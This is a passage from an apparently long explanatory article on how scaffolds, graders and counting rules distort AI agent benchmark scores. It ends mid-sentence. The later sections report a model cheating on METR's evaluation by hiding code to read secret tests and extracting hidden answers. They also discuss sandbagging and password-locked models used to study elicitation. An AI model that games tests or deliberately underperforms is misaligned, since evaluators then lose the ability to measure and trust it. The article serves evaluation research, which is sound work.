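On the anchor tasks, B looks one unit worse than A, so the link adds one unit to everything. The prediction is right for editing but 44 points too high for web research and 22 points too high for the whole test. The whole-test score needed no correction, since the model scores 50% with either scaffold. Using anchor tasks of both kinds would fix the total, but only for tests with the same mix of tasks.

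Yao and colleagues found that changing the scaffold affected one model's scores much more on some tasks than on others. On the 274 general tasks, Kimi-K3 scored 65.1 with the scaffold Codex and 67.3 with the scaffold OpenClaw. On 26 tasks that also involved images or other media, it scored 28.1 with Codex and 72.7 with OpenClaw. An evaluator who used the general tasks as anchors would expect a difference of about 2 points on the media tasks, but the actual difference was almost 45.

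Separate links for each type of task would not be safe either, because which scaffold does better can depend on the model even within one type. On the media tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 22 points higher with Claude Code than with Codex, but GPT-5.6 Terra scored 12 points higher with Codex. On tasks that require recovering from an error, Gemma-4-31B scored 16 points higher with OpenCode than with Goose, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored almost 4 points higher with Goose.

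Hardy and colleagues found signs of the problem across the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated an 84% probability that the scaffold affected which tasks agents solved more than the model did, which is suggestive but not conclusive. They also note that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising the total, as in the example above.

School test developers can check each anchor item because thousands of pupils answer it. Agent evaluations have far fewer attempts. If 13 models each try a task once with each scaffold, and about half succeed, the estimated change in the task's difficulty has a 95% margin of about ±1.5 units. Reducing this to ±0.5 would take over 120 attempts per scaffold on every anchor task. Evaluators need fewer attempts if they pool tasks of one type, but they must know in advance which types matter.

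Linking is more promising for rough rankings than for individual scores. Hardy and colleagues fitted the many-facet model, with added interaction terms, to all nine benchmarks. They compared its ranking of AI models with the rankings on four other benchmarks. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, its ranking averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. Three of these comparisons included only six or seven AI models, and the intervals for the two methods overlap. Still, the many-facet model did better on all four benchmarks, which is some evidence that it removed part of what scaffolds and benchmarks had added to the scores.

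### One scaffold, several, or the best one for each model

If the effect cannot be subtracted, evaluators have to decide which scaffolds to run. Two models on Online Mind2Web show how much depends on this choice. Kapoor and colleagues ran both on the same 300 tasks with two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use:

| | SeeAct only | Browser-Use only | Average of both | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
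| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 42.3% | 32.0% | 37.2% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 38.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 wins in the first and last columns, and Claude Sonnet 4 wins in the other two. Kapoor and colleagues observe that OpenAI's models generally did better with SeeAct and Anthropic's with Browser-Use, although GPT-4.1 was an exception.

A single fixed scaffold is the cheapest choice, and it keeps differences between scaffolds out of the comparison. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of the evaluation company Vals AI, the top three models in September 2026 scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, all with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. Such a ranking is valid for that scaffold but favours models that happen to suit it. A fixed scaffold also doesn't correct faults elsewhere, such as broken tasks. All three scores are above 83.6%, the most a model could score without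 passing any of the tasks that OpenAI judged to be broken.

Using several scaffolds and averaging the results reduces the influence of any one of them, at a price that depends on the benchmark. If the agreement between two scaffolds is r, the agreement between averages over k scaffolds is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On CORE-Bench Hard, where r is 0.852, one scaffold gives a fairly dependable order. On Online Mind2Web, where r is 0.151, raising the agreement to 0.75 would take 17 scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues spent over $450 on an average run of that benchmark, so 17 runs would cost more than $7,600 per model, even if that many suitable scaffolds existed.

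Hardy and colleagues calculate that with the existing scaffolds, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of Online Mind2Web's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helps more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on one benchmark tends to average out over nine. But the resulting ranking covers more than web browsing, so it is less useful to someone who cares only about that.

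The third option is to give each model the scaffold that suits it best. This comes closest to how developers present their own models, and it avoids penalizing a model for a bad match. But choosing the highest of several scores also favors lucky ones. Suppose seven scaffolds are equally good for a model, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the seven scores will then be about 4 points too high on average. A developer who tries more scaffolds than its competitors will tend to report a more inflated score.

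Evaluators can avoid the bonus by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Yao and colleagues did this with their ten models. Choosing a scaffold for each model, rather than using the best single scaffold for all of them, raised the share of new tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The average score with partial credit changed by at most 0.14 points in either direction. Much of the apparent benefit of matching scaffolds to models therefore disappeared on new tasks, though some remained for complete solutions.

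Someone choosing a product does not need to separate the effects of the model and its scaffold, because the product includes both. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the nine benchmarks rank combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluators comparing models publish the scaffold's full settings and run at least two models with at least two scaffolds on the same tasks. Four runs, one for each pairing, are enough to compute the interaction between model and scaffold, and repeating them shows whether it is larger than the noise. If the interaction is small compared with the gap between the models, one fixed scaffold is enough. If it is as large as the gap, as on Online Mind2Web, the evaluator can report each model's score with each scaffold but has no basis for saying which model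 is better.

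## What happens when the scaffold and the grader are both at fault?

A faulty scaffold and a faulty grader can hide each other. If the scaffold does the work for the model, even a perfect grader gives every model the same mark. If the model does the work but the grader doesn't check whether the result is right, the marks still reveal little about the model. A team that includes the developers of ComtradeBench, a data retrieval benchmark, found both faults in it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes what happened when they repaired each fault separately and then both together.

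### A scaffold that did the work

ComtradeBench simulates an unreliable online database of trade statistics. The database delivers records page by page, repeats some of them, mixes in summary rows and sometimes returns an error that goes away on a second request. An agent has to collect every record, remove the duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest with a log of its actions and a short report that includes the number of records.

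The agent therefore has to decide when to retry, whether it has reached the last page and which rows to drop. In the original scaffold, ordinary code made these decisions and also submitted the records. The model mostly filled in a template, for instance by choosing which query to run.

A script with no language model averaged 96.8 out of 100 on the ten tasks. In *ComtradeBench*, the page that introduced the benchmark, MateFin took this as confirmation that the tasks were "well-calibrated and solvable". That conclusion is reasonable if the script is treated as a reference solution, which should pass. But the script is also a scripted policy, which should score far below capable models, and the two leading models, Kimi and Claude, averaged only 97.5. The script's score can't settle which interpretation is right, because a task that a short program can do may still be a fair test of a model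 working alone. The evaluator has to check whether the model or the scaffold made the decisions during the models' runs.

Some models did score lower, with GPT-5 averaging 93.2 and Llama-3.3-70B averaging 89.3. On one task, in which the database becomes less reliable as the agent makes progress, the systems were up to 79 points apart. A difference of that size changes a ten-task average by 7.9 points, which could explain nearly all of the gap between Llama and Claude.

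### A grader that marked the report

The original grader awarded up to 100 points in six categories. To test it, the team made three submissions for a task with 2,345 records. One was empty, one contained 2,345 invented records, and one contained the correct records. All three had the same log, and each included an accurate count of its own records.

| Category, with its purpose according to MateFin | Maximum | Empty | Invented | Correct |
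|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: all rows present, with the right values | 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Completeness: no missing records | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Robustness: faults handled, with evidence in the log | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Efficiency: few unnecessary requests | 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Data quality: no duplicates or summary rows | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Observability: a structured log | 10 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
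| Total | 100 | 64.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

The invented records scored the same as the correct ones, and the empty submission got full marks for completeness. The grader scored correctness by comparing the number of submitted lines with the number the agent itself had reported. It never compared the records with the true ones. In another test, correct records lost about 40 points when the accompanying report contradicted them.

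The original release already contained a hint of this. On the first eight tasks, an older Kimi model averaged 94.4 and the script averaged 96.6. The model lost most of its points on the two tasks with temporary errors, and MateFin explained that the grader required logged evidence of retries as well as correct output.

This grader gives invented and correct records the same mark, so its Youden's J for this type of wrong answer is effectively zero, and a statistical correction could not have fixed its scores.

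### Repairing one fault at a time

The team built a reduced scaffold that leaves every decision to the model, including writing out the final records and submitting them. They also wrote a new grader that compares the submission with the true records, which they know because their own program generates them. It calculates precision, the share of submitted rows that are right, and recall, the share of true records that the agent submitted. It then combines them:

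F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that submits two-thirds of the records and nothing else has a precision of 1 and an F₁ of 0.80, while invented records score zero.

Seven models attempted one task five times with each scaffold, and both graders marked every attempt. The task has 25 distinct records, with duplicates mixed in. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

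| | Old scaffold, old grader | Reduced scaffold, old grader | Old scaffold, new grader | Reduced scaffold, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 | 0.781 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.987 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
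| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Replacing only the grader left all seven models tied, because the old scaffold had submitted byte-identical files whichever model was running. The new grader correctly gave these files full marks, but the marks reflected the scaffold's work rather than the models'. Because the files were identical, no later correction to these results could recover differences between the models.

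Replacing only the scaffold separated the models' scores, but the old grader's scores were inaccurate. Llama scored 0.523 without submitting any correct records. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 both submitted perfect data, yet the old grader scored them 18 points apart. Real differences in their logs or number of requests may explain part of that gap.

The old scaffold clearly hid the old grader's fault, because it submitted only correct records and the grader's failure to check them had no effect on the scores. There is less evidence that the old grader hid the differences between models. With the reduced scaffold, the old grader still ranked the four perfect models above GPT-4o, and GPT-4o above the two models that scored zero. It distorted the gaps more than it hid them, although Llama was only 9 points behind GPT-4o and might have overtaken it in another five attempts.

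### What the repaired scores measure

Even with both repairs, four of the seven models tie at 1.000. The other three models' failures had little to do with duplicates.

GPT-4o started by requesting page 0, although the pages are numbered from 1. The database rejected the request but attached the same "retry" flag that it uses for temporary errors. In 14 of 30 attempts, GPT-4o tried page 1 after three or four rejections and then completed the task perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up and submitted no records. Recovering from a misleading message is a useful skill, but an evaluator could also call the message a fault in the test, since retrying the same request can never succeed. A script that starts at page 0 and follows the flag would have exposed the problem before any model ran.

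GPT-4o-mini never made a valid submission. Llama could collect records but did not submit them. In a separate test, a half-reduced scaffold used code to handle the pages and write the final file, and Llama retrieved about 83% of the records, matching GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6. Its scores of zero with the reduced scaffold were therefore probably due to having to copy out the records itself.

Having to copy out records limits every model's score on long tasks. One record takes about 54 tokens, so copying out the 750 records of one task would take about 40,000. The team allowed reasoning models 12,000 tokens, which caps F₁ at 0.46, and other models 6,000, which caps it at 0.26. They left that task out of their averages. The tasks they kept have at most 60 records, which fit within both limits.

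A wider test, with eight models and ten attempts at each of five tasks, gives better evidence that the repaired benchmark measures data retrieval. In one task, the page contents change between requests. Claude Fable 5 recovered every record in all ten attempts, while GPT-5, GPT-4o and two smaller Claude models usually missed about a third. The models that missed records still submitted clean ones without duplicates, so the work of copying does not explain the difference.

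### When does a score belong to the model?

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* sets two conditions for attributing a score to the model alone. The model must make every decision the test is meant to measure, and the grader must give higher marks to work that is more correct. If the scaffold makes some of those decisions, evaluators can either let the model make them or report the score as the joint performance of the model and scaffold.

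Models must also be able to differ on a decision, and the decision must affect the result. The half-reduced scaffold left the model one important choice, whether to retry or skip a page after an error. In 120 attempts, no model chose to skip, so the scores contained no information about how well the models make that choice, and more attempts of the same kind would not have helped.

To apply these conditions, evaluators have to decide which decisions a test is meant to measure. Meeting the conditions is also not enough. In the task with 750 records, the model made every decision and the grader checked the true data, but the token limit still determined most of the score.

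The team summarizes each audit on a "validity card". The card lists a series of checks, each marked "pass", "fail" or "not probed", and fixed rules turn them into the strongest claim that the score supports:

| What the grader responds to | Who makes the decisions | Strongest claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | The model | The model's capability | ComtradeBench after both repairs, apart from the copying limit |
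| Correct results | The scaffold, at least in part | Performance of this model with this scaffold | τ-bench |
| A match with a specification | Not probed | The output fits the specification | BFCL |
| Form and self-report | Any | The agent reports its work in the expected form | ComtradeBench as released |

The claim in the first row also requires runs repeated from the same starting point to give identical results. A "pass" for the grader covers only the kinds of wrong submission that the team planted, and a "fail" can rest on thin evidence. For example, τ-bench failed the check on decisions because changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points on 15 tasks, but repeating a run unchanged moved another model's score by 13 points.

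### A prediction that depended on the grader

In June 2026, the team preregistered their prediction and method of analysis. They expected agents to do worse when errors became more frequent during a task than when the error rate was constant, with the same average. They would count the prediction as confirmed if at least one leading reasoning model showed this effect in the old grader's scores.

An early run that departed from the plan showed no effect. The team then followed the plan, using the reduced scaffold and 20 attempts per condition for each of three models. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower when errors became more frequent (95% interval 0.002 to 0.023, p = 0.034), which confirmed the prediction under the registered rule. But GPT-5 had submitted equally good data in both conditions, and the difference was less than 0.0001 when the same attempts were scored with the new grader.

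The team attributes the effect to parts of the old grader's mark that do not depend on the data, but it could also be chance. With three models tested at the 5% level, there is up to a 14% chance that at least one shows an effect that isn't there. Either way, the same attempts confirmed the prediction with one grader and gave no support for it with the other.

The team avoided a second wrong conclusion by comparing the models with a script that always retries. In a non-preregistered follow-up, they limited the number of requests and lowered the limit partway through the attempts with rising errors. All three models now retrieved fewer records in that condition, by 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points, but the script lost 9.6 points. The request limit alone was enough to produce the effect, so the drop was not evidence that the models had made poor decisions under pressure.

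### How common is the double fault?

ComtradeBench covers one narrow kind of work, and the main experiment used one task with five attempts per model and scaffold. GPT-4o's score of 0.400 means it succeeded twice in five attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 5% to 85%.

The team was also auditing its own benchmark, which gave it full access to the scaffold and the true records but meant that the same people judged what was wrong and designed the repairs. They had released the scaffold, grader and scores before they suspected the double fault, so they did not build the benchmark to demonstrate it. But they chose to study the benchmark after seeing its strange results, so the size of the effect can't be generalized to other benchmarks.

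Their own survey of nine benchmarks' graders suggests that this combination is rare. They classified four graders by running them and five by reading their code. Only ComtradeBench's graded nothing but form and self-report, though they judged that ToolBench's LLM judge could also accept invented results.

### The same two repairs on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench provides an independent comparison. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after a switch to the Claude Code scaffold and then regrading by the benchmark's own team. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, part of the problem was the range of answers that the grader accepted, which the team had calculated from three runs of each task. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, tiny rounding differences could make a correct answer fail. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, found the errors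 when he tried the new scaffold.

The fourth combination, the old scaffold with corrected grading, is missing. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's leaderboard, gives a regraded score only for the top run. But the missing score can be estimated roughly. With the old scaffold, Opus 4.5 passed 19 of 45 tasks. Regrading affected eight tasks, so it could have added between zero and eight passes, out of the 44 tasks that remained after the team removed an impossible one:

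| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original grading | Corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 42% | 43% to 61% (estimate) |
| Claude Code | 78% | 95% |

Changing only the scaffold revealed a large difference, unlike on ComtradeBench. The estimate covers only the errors the team found in the Claude Code run, so it may miss others that answers from the old scaffold would have exposed.

A later revision suggests that they did, or that something else had held the old scaffold back. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched the records of agents' runs and found errors in 15 tasks. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as a result that the agent could read from an existing file without running the code. They corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. They then ran three models with both the old scaffold and the one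 made by each model's own developer:

| | Old scaffold | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning effort | 51.3% | 94.9% |

The gap for Opus 4.5 shrank from 36 points to 8 points, or three tasks. The new tasks cannot explain all of the change. Opus 4.5 passed 32 tasks with the old scaffold, of which at most ten were new, so it passed at least 22 of the 29 older tasks. It had passed only 19 of the original 45. At least three older tasks must therefore have changed from fail to pass, because of better grading, clearer questions or a different run. The two experiments are too different to show how much each contributed.

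For GPT-5.4, the gap was still 44 points after the corrections. Impossible tasks cannot explain it, because the model solved each of the 39 tasks with at least one scaffold. Another fault in the setup caused part of the gap. In at least two of GPT-5.4's runs with the old scaffold, links to the paper's files pointed to the wrong place. In one of those runs, the model searched the web instead and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 encountered the same kind of broken link on that task, repaired it and passed. Running a reference solution through the old scaffold would have exposed the broken links.

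But GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks with the old scaffold, so two cases explain little of the gap. The scaffold also changed how the model worked. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs with the old scaffold, but in only 1% with its developer's scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of the model and the scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

On both benchmarks, the old scaffold kept some answers from reaching the grader. ComtradeBench's scaffold prevented the models' mistakes, so nobody saw that the grader would accept them. CORE-Bench's early agents rarely got far enough to produce the unusual but correct answers that its grader rejected. Evaluators who change a scaffold should therefore test the grader again with answers from the new runs, even if it passed every earlier test.

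## How far does a corrected score estimate underlying capability?

Once evaluators have repaired the scaffold and corrected for the grader's errors, a score of 0.30 means the model and scaffold together solved about 30% of the tasks. Whether the model can solve more than that depends on what "capability" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### Three accounts of capability

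On the simplest account, a capability is the success rate under stated conditions, which include the tasks, the prompt, the scaffold and the token limit. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, trace this account to classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and was meant for testing people. It treats a score as

observed score = true score + random error,

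where the true score is the average that a person would get over many equivalent tests. Jo and Wilson argue that nearly all AI evaluations adopt this account without saying so, because they report average accuracy and call it capability.

The second account concerns the best performance that reasonable elicitation can bring out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model "exhibits" a capability if it responds well to the prompts in the test, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may tell it to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French-English dictionary in the prompt.

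In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a related definition, under which a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They define "trying" so that it applies to systems that may not literally try anything. They argue that finding a prompt under which the model reliably succeeds is not enough to show a capability, because the success may be a coincidence. For example, if a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to every question, the model can answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers.

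The third account treats capability as a latent trait that evaluators infer from the pattern of answers to many items. The item response curves that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels are based on this account. Under it, two models with the same percentage score can have different abilities if they failed different questions.

Jo and Wilson also describe a version in which the trait is a set of skills that a model either has or lacks. A model with the skills for a question still slips with probability s, and a model without them guesses correctly with probability g. If these rates are the same for every question, and the model has the necessary skills for a share π of the questions, then

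expected score = π(1 − s) + (1 − π)g.

This has the same form as the equation for a grader's errors, with the question in place of the grader. Suppose s is 0.10 and the questions have four options, so g is 0.25. A score of 0.30 then means π is 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. If nobody could guess the answers, the same score would mean π is 33%. Correcting the grader's marks doesn't change either figure, because a lucky guess is still a correct answer.

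| Account of capability | What a corrected score of 0.30 estimates | What the evaluator still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Success under stated conditions | The capability itself | Whether the tasks and conditions are the ones that matter |
| Best performance with reasonable elicitation | A minimum, if the successes are genuine | How much better elicitation would add |
| Latent trait | Nothing directly, though the individual marks are evidence | How hard the items are, and how often models guess or slip |

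The strongest claim on a validity card is that a score measures the model's capability. This claim is safest on the first account, but even there the test conditions matter. Jo and Wilson point out that prompts, sampling settings and surrounding text shift a model's results systematically, while classical test theory assumes that errors are random. If every question uses the same prompt, adding more questions makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the prompt's effect.

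### Why a success shows more than a failure

If a model solves a task honestly and the grader is right, the model was able to solve it on that attempt. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a broken tool, an unclear instruction or a poor prompt may have caused it. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a man who misjudges Ming vases and forgeries in a badly lit room but hasn't lost his ability to tell them apart.

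Repeating an attempt rules out bad luck as the cause of failure, but not the other causes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a task out of reach if the model's success rate is below about 2.3%, the upper 95% bound when all 128 attempts fail. That bound applies only to the prompt and settings used in those attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues note that showing a model lacks a capability is difficult because an untried prompt might work.

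A single success doesn't show that the model can do the task reliably, and an average can hide the difference. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Another solves nine of the tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four. If the second model succeeds in 24 of its 40 attempts, both models score 60%:

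| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 60% | 90% |
| Tasks solved every time | 60% | 0% |

A company that wants to automate the work should look at the last row, while an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could ever do something dangerous should look at the row above it. The figure in that row tends to rise with the number of attempts, partly through lucky guesses, so it should be reported with that number.

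### A range from reviewing the failures

Evaluators can read the records of failed attempts to work out how much scaffold faults might have lowered a score. Suppose the corrected score is 0.30 and a review attributes 20% of the failures to scaffold faults. Failures make up 0.70 of attempts, so the faults affected 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 of all attempts. With the faults repaired, the model might pass none or all of the affected attempts, so its score could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.44.

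In general, if the corrected score is c and a share f of the failures involved a fault, the repaired score lies between

c and c + f(1 − c).

The reviewers have to read true failures, and a sample of answers that the grader marked "incorrect" would include some correct ones. The 200 randomly chosen answers in the earlier example avoid this problem because people labelled them. Of those, 140 were incorrect, and 20% of these failures would be 28 answers.

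The same sample gives the sampling error. The lower end of the range is 60 out of 200, or 0.30 ± 0.06, and the upper end is 88 out of 200, or 0.44 ± 0.07. Including both margins, the range runs from about 0.24 to 0.51.

An evaluator who wants a single figure could assume that the model would do as well on the 28 affected tasks as on the other 172, of which it solved 60. That gives 35%. But the scaffold is more likely to break on long tasks, which are also usually harder, so 35% is probably too high. Repairing the scaffold and rerunning the affected tasks would give a better estimate.

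The lower end holds only if the successes were genuine. If a tenth of the correct answers came from a leak that the repair closes, the score could fall to 0.27. Evaluators should therefore review some successes too.

The model's capability may exceed the upper end, because reviewers can count only the faults they can see in the records. A broken link leaves an error message, but if a poor prompt leads the model to produce mediocre work, nothing in the record shows that the prompt was at fault.

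### Memorized answers and extra demands

Repairing the scaffold and correcting for grading errors does not remove credit for answers the model memorized in training. Withholding a document that the model needs for a task can expose memorized answers, but this works only on tasks built around such a document.

*Design*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, separates three things that people tend to confuse: the capability of interest, the kind of task that stands in for it, and the particular tasks on the test. GSM8K and FrontierMath are both presented as measures of mathematical ability, but they use very different kinds of problem. A model may have memorized the particular problems on a test, or its developer may have trained it heavily on problems of that kind. Newly written problems of the same kind would expose memorization but not the specialized training, because a model trained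 that way would do well on them too and might still be poor at other mathematics.

Extra demands, by contrast, make a model look less capable. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time, with independent errors, passes the exercise about 60% of the time, even though the additions are no harder.

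Evaluators can separate such demands from the skill of interest by supplying the results of the earlier steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes three measurements for models that handle images as well as text: ordinary performance, performance when given correct results for the steps a task depends on, and performance when given false ones. For instance, if a model has to read a chart before calculating a growth rate, an evaluator could give it the figures from the chart. A large improvement would suggest that the model can do the calculation but struggles with reading charts.

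The method covers only the dependencies that the evaluator has listed. In the ComtradeBench task with 750 records, someone would first have had to notice that the task required copying out the records.

### When the counting rule matters more than the grader

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended mostly on how to count cheating. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

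METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

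The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. A more accurate grader would not narrow this gap, because the three rows can differ in what is counted even when they are based on the same record of what happened in every attempt.

Each rule suits a different question. If the task's rules are among the stated conditions, cheating is a failure and 11.3 hours is the right estimate. An attempt in which the model cheated shows little about whether it could have solved the task honestly, so someone who wants to know that has a reason to discard the attempt. But discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information, and the upper limit of the interval rose to more than a year of continuous work.

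If it had been unable to cheat, the model might have solved anywhere from none of those tasks to all of them. The first and last rows therefore roughly bracket its honest performance, as 0.30 and 0.44 did in the failure review. The upper figure is also an extrapolation beyond the length of the tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

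METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

Known-answer items can help with part of this problem. Before running a model, the evaluator could run a script that tries to read the hidden tests, and block access if the script succeeds. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions may help. Neither measure shows how the model would have done without cheating in the attempts where it cheated.

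METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use. In the most troublesome case, called sandbagging, the model deliberately performs below its capability when tested. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers build into a model for research from sandbagging that emerges from the model's own training. Either way, the grader correctly marks the answers wrong, and a review of the failures may find no fault in the evaluation. The score then underestimates what the model can do, even though it accurately records how the model performed.

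### Models with a known hidden skill

To check whether an elicitation method works, evaluators need a model that has a skill it doesn't normally show. They rarely know of one, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password is the known answer, and the researchers tried to recover it without using the password.

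They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. Training on a few good worked answers usually recovered most of the hidden performance. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one subject often recovered performance in others too, even when those subjects had different passwords.

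The method was less reliable when the worked answers came from a weaker model. The locked model then outperformed the weaker one but often scored far lower than it did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation that looked for dangerous capabilities in Claude 3 by training it on answers from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This often worked, but it requires the model to get some answers right. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution. Elicitation is therefore least reliable when a hidden skill exceeds what people can demonstrate and the model's visible attempts almost never succeed.

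A test of elicitation also needs models that aren't concealing abilities, because training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team had to work out which models were concealing their abilities. The team trained the models on a single example, expecting this to improve an ordinary model less than a larger set would. The training recovered the password-locked models' hidden performance and always raised their scores above those they got with the password, so it did more than undo the lock. The paper warns that false alarms would have been difficult to avoid reliably, because ordinary models can improve too.

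Suppose a locked model scores 20% without its password, 60% with it and 66% after training. If the same training raises an ordinary model from 30% to 36%, the evaluator can't tell whether the ordinary model's gain reflects ability it already had or ability it learned in training. For some purposes this doesn't matter, because users who can train the model themselves can get the six points either way.

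The main doubt is whether locked models resemble ordinary ones. An ordinary model's weak performance may depend on its prompt in much more complicated ways than a locked model's depends on a password. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models had been trained specifically to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked after training, though the amount was still small.

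Later work strengthens this doubt. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting and further training easily unlock the earlier kinds of test model, so success on them may reflect a weak lock more than a good method. It also calls for evidence that the hidden skill is still there, because a good elicitation method will seem to fail if the training that was meant to hide the skill destroyed it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovering hidden skills across eleven password-locked models. This is a broader test than one or two models would give, but researchers had created all the locks.

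These results are most useful for rejecting methods. If a method can't recover a skill hidden behind a simple lock, evaluators have little reason to trust its negative results on other models. A method that recovers 90% of the hidden performance has passed a test, but evaluators shouldn't divide an ordinary model's score by 0.9. That would apply a recovery rate measured on one model to a different model. The same problem arises with a judge's error rates, but here evaluators can't label a sample to check whether the rate still holds.

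### Do ability estimates predict success on new tasks?

An estimate of ability should help predict performance on tasks that were not on the test, but an average score is of very little use for predicting performance on individual tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition does not indicate which problems it will solve, even if one is known to be easy and another very hard.

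Their alternative is to rate every question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then estimated a model's ability on each scale by plotting its success rate against the level of demand. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability on that scale is only 2.

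A model's profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test. The supplement to the published version of the study contrasts this with factor analysis, which extracts abilities from the scores of a whole group of models. Researchers then have to work out what each ability means.

To test prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models. It learned from the ratings of some questions, and the model's results on them, to predict the model's success on others. They measured how well it separated successes from failures with a statistic called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They also measured how far the predicted success rates were from the actual ones. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions from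 the text of the questions. These are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models:

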